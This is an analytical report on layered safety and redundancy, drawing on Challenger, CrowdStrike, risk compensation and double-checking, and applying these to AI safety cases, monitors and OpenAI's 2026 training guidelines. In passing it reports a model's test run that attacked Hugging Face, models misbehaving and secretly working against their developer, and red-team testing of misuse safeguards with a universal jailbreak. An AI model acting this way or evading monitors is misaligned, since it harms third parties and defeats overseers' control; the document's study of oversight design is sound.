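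Finally, an organisation may take bigger risks because it feels well protected, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the booster rockets, and NASA's managers thought of the second ring as a backup for the first. This made it easier for them to accept damage to the first ring on earlier flights, and then to launch on an unusually cold morning. The cold stiffened both rings, and neither sealed the joint.

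Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the reasoning is consistent, but not how often real organisations behave this way.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), an essay on the design researcher Don Norman's website, adds a fourth reason to Sagan's three. Norman has argued elsewhere that people work around security measures that get in their way, for example by propping open a locked door. Similarly, if a filter keeps blocking legitimate work, developers could route the work through a system without the filter.

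### The CrowdStrike update

Security software can introduce a shared fault even when no insider is involved. CrowdStrike, an American company, makes a program that monitors computers for attacks. The program runs deep inside the operating system, which gives it access to almost everything but also means that a fault in it can crash the whole machine.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new instructions for detecting attacks on Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the instructions referred to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Earlier tests hadn't revealed the mismatch because the test instructions accepted any value for the 21st item, so the program never needed to read it.

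CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. Many kept crashing before they could download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours.

Some CrowdStrike customers had kept the program one version behind so that other people would discover any faults first. This didn't protect them, because the setting applied only to new versions of the program and not to the detection instructions, which went to everyone at once. In terms of common-cause failure, the faulty file was the shared cause and the simultaneous delivery was the coupling mechanism. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company introduced staged releases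 afterwards.

The outage shows that a protective layer needs safeguards of its own. It doesn't prove that those customers would have been safer without the program, since nobody knows how many attacks it had stopped. An AI company runs a similar risk with a monitor that can read every agent's work and stop any agent. A faulty update could halt the whole company, and an attacker who took control of the monitor would gain access to everything it watches.

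### Do safer cars make worse drivers?

Researchers have tested social shirking and overcompensation most thoroughly in road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the American economist Sam Peltzman examined the rules that made carmakers fit seat belts and other safety features, and found that they had not reduced total road deaths. He argued that protected drivers took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit and shifted some of the deaths from people in cars to pedestrians.

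Later studies of seat belt laws mostly contradict Peltzman's theory. Evans and Graham's *Risk Reduction or Risk Compensation?* (1991) found a substantial fall in deaths among people in the front seats and only weak evidence of a rise among pedestrians and cyclists, who would be the victims if belted drivers became reckless. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) used data on belt use in each American state and found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant support for his theory. But the reduction was much smaller than the government's road safety agency assumed, so planners who relied on the official estimate would still have overestimated the benefit.

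A study of Munich taxis had results closer to Peltzman's. Taxis with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. A driver notices better brakes at every corner and can use them to reach the next customer sooner, whereas a seat belt doesn't help anyone drive faster.

In *Risky Business* (2000), James Hedlund, an American road safety researcher, proposed four conditions under which people offset a protection by taking more risks. They must notice the protection, be affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be free to change it. AI developers often meet all four. Engineers know which monitors are running, they are under pressure to finish a test, and they can decide to restart it.

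It takes a large change in behaviour to cancel out a strong layer. If a layer stops a share s of harmful cases, and people who rely on it create a share o more of them, the remaining harm is

(1 − s)(1 + o)

times what it was before. The layer does more harm than good only if o is greater than s/(1 − s). A layer that stops 90% of cases would still help unless people created ten times as many, but 11% more would be enough to cancel out a layer that stops only 10%. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when it rests on a weak layer, such as a reassuring policy document.

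### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. If each nurse misses 10% of errors and they check independently, only 1% of errors get past both. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 30%, 9% get past both, which is barely better than one careful nurse. If each misses more than about 32%, the two together miss more errors than one careful nurse would.

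*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. In the studies that reported compliance, nurses carried out the required double check for between 52% and 97% of doses. No study looked at whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

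The review concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that two checks are better than one. This does not show that the second check is useless, and the studies rarely established whether it was independent. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) later watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. Almost none of the compulsory double checks were independent. The second nurse usually already knew the first nurse's answer.

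The evidence from roads and hospitals suggests that people usually offset some of a new layer's protection by taking less care, but seldom all of it. The offset seems to be close to zero for seat belts, but it can be nearly complete when people can trade the protection for speed or convenience, as the taxi drivers did with their brakes. Nobody has measured it well for double-checking. A developer who adds a second human reviewer should therefore expect some benefit, but would need to test the two reviewers together to know how much. Withholding the first reviewer's verdict from the second takes almost no effort and removes one obvious reason for both to err on the same case.

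### Who has to say yes?

How much a second reviewer helps also depends on how the two decisions combine. Larry Heimann, a political scientist, developed this point in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). An organisation can make a mistake by going ahead when it should stop, or by stopping when it should go ahead. If every unit must approve a launch, a single refusal can stop a bad launch but can also stop a good one. If one unit's approval is enough, a good launch is less likely to be blocked, but a single mistaken approval lets a bad one through.

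The table gives an example with two independent units. Each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous launches and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones.

| Arrangement | Dangerous launches approved | Safe launches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One unit decides | 10% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 19% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 1% |

Adding a unit without changing how decisions combine therefore reduces one error rate and increases the other. To reduce both, an organisation needs at least three units. If two out of three have to approve, both error rates fall to 2.8%.

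Whether a decision should need everyone's approval or just one person's depends on which error would do more harm. An AI developer about to release a potentially dangerous model should probably require everyone's approval, since it can release a safe model a month later but may be unable to recall a dangerous one. Any one engineer should be able to pause a suspicious agent, because if two had to agree and one was asleep, the agent would keep running. Regulators and campaigners often end up with the arrangement that is worst for safety, though nobody chose it. For example, a company that can move its headquarters to the state with the weakest rules needs only that state's approval.

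Heimann built on Martin Landau, an American political scientist who defended duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Reformers at the time wanted to save money by giving each task to a single agency. Landau answered that no other agency could then cover for one that failed, so a single failure could stop the whole service. With overlapping agencies, a government can be more reliable than any of its parts. He pointed to the American constitution, which divides power among two houses of Congress, a president, courts and states. This division helps when one of them goes wrong, though it otherwise looks wasteful.

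Landau and Sagan are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Landau's argument requires parts that can fail separately, while Sagan describes parts that affect each other. Landau's warning fits AI policy well. A government that closed its AI regulator because companies already test their models would save money in every year without an accident. Sagan's warning fits a company that adds a fifth reviewer to a committee whose members all trust the chairman.

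### Making the case for a backup

A developer that relies on another layer should be able to explain why. Companies in older industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence.

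Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for an imaginary company. Its AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. By "novice" they mean someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company wants to show that, with its safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm. It has to support four main claims:

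- The assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices in one particular way.
- The company's tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work.
- If the risk rises towards the limit, the company can bring it down within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The company tests the safeguards by paying skilled people to get answers to a set of harmful requests and recording how long it takes them. In the main test, it switches off account bans, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for other weaknesses. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. A separate team determines the penalty by trying to open new accounts after a ban.

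The next step turns these times into a risk. Let p_pre(t) be a novice's chance of success after working for a time t with an unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) the chance with a protected one. If the novice makes Q requests per unit of time and loses a total time E(r) to getting r requests past the safeguards, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In other words, the novice can get as far as before but needs longer, and many will give up first.

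Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting ten weeks and half lasting 30. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.2 points with an assistant that has no safeguards. The average attempt lasts 20 weeks, so it succeeds 1% of the time without AI and 4% with the assistant. Over ten attempts, the assistant adds 0.3 successes a year. If novices lose two hours to safeguards for every useful hour, their chance of success falls to a third of 4%, or about 1.3%, and the assistant adds about 0.03 successes a year.

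The company can also use the model to estimate what would happen if its safeguards suddenly failed. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a jailbreak that works on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attempts already under way needed time to succeed. A company that could repair the fault or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk passed the limit. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the model's assumptions.

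The same calculation can include protection outside the company. Clymer and colleagues leave it out of their safety case, but they explain that it would lower either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the harm if it does. Suppose the company's figure of 0.03 successes a year already assumed that DNA firms would stop half of all attempts, and its limit was 0.05. If the firms stopped screening, the figure would double to about 0.06 and exceed the limit, even though nothing at the company had changed. The company therefore depends on the screening and needs a way to learn if it stops.

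Much of the evidence in the example is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave harms that happen within days for future work. The claim that the safeguards will stay in place depends mainly on the company's own commitments, which can change a lot, as they did when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

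A safety case can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer left more than 40% of the hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser signed off the work without checking it properly. Several organisations were responsible for the Nimrod's safety, and each relied too much on the others, as Sagan would have expected.

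### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its results. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

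OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines divide the work among several people, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training run.

In Heimann's terms, this is a chain in which everyone must approve. If three reviewers each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous runs, and their errors are independent, all three would approve only 0.8% of those runs. If each also wrongly blocks 5% of safe runs, together they would block about 14%. But the reviewers read the same safety case, so if it leaves out a danger, all three may miss it. The written dissent is probably the best protection against this, if its author can examine the underlying evidence as well as the safety case.

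OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would give vetoes to many parties, adding the board and members of the technical staff. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that a list of known risks could amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an agent's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Nuclear regulators similarly learn from accident precursors.

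OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model secretly working against the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

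### Four checks

A safety case that relies on another layer should pass at least four checks. AI developers already do parts of all four, but mostly for safeguards inside their own companies.

A developer can find shared dependencies by listing everything each layer needs in order to work, including its model, logs, network, suppliers, staff and budget. Anything that appears under two layers could disable both if it failed. Chemical engineers have to do something similar before they may count two safeguards as independent. At OpenAI, such a list would have shown that the isolation of every agent in the July test depended on one shared software service. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services. OpenAI's guidelines also recommend attacking every service that a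 model could access during training. But no AI developer seems to have published a full list of dependencies, which would have to include the regulator's dependence on the developer's own reports.

A developer can test the layers with one switched off, for example by turning off a filter and measuring how much the monitor behind it catches. The developer should score the monitor only on the cases the filter would miss, because the monitor's overall miss rate is a poor guide to how it handles those cases.

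The test also needs a safe setting. OpenAI had its filters off in July when it ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It learned what the remaining layers could do, but another company was harmed. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Earlier in July, it had replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved. New safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Such replays test all the safeguards together, so they don't show what would happen if one were lost. Testing with a layer off is an established way to measure what a model can do, but using it to measure how well a backup layer works is still mostly a proposal.

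**Naming who is responsible for the backup** makes shirking harder, because one person then knows that the task is theirs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The September guidelines also make a senior leader answerable for each training run and let this affect the leader's performance review. Naming someone is therefore at least partly established practice inside the company.

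Organisations rarely arrange to back each other up. Hugging Face never agreed to be the backup for OpenAI's sandbox, and Services Australia did not know that it was one. A developer that relies on a DNA firm or a cloud provider should ask what that company will watch for, how quickly it will act and whom it will call. Yang's results showed that referring a dangerous action to a human is also a safeguard only if someone reads the referral and usually decides correctly.

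Some industries have rules for stopping or limiting operation when a layer of protection is lost. Nuclear operators are not allowed to keep running without one level of defence just because the others remain, and an airline's minimum equipment list limits how long an aircraft may fly with a broken part. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert comes fairly close to such a rule. It covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August, OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until their computing environments met a higher security standard. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers, so there will always be an argument for doing less of it.

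The 30-minute rule depends on an alert, and a monitor that has stopped working doesn't send any. The September guidelines also call for an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alert in time, and for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the safety case. OpenAI was reportedly still putting these measures in place when it published them. Nuclear and aviation regulators set deadlines for how long a system may run while a particular safeguard is out of service, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have set any publicly.

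A company can withdraw a stopping rule that it wrote itself. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would be whether a developer can reliably monitor its model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), so a company that had lost that ability could not build a stronger one.

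OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.
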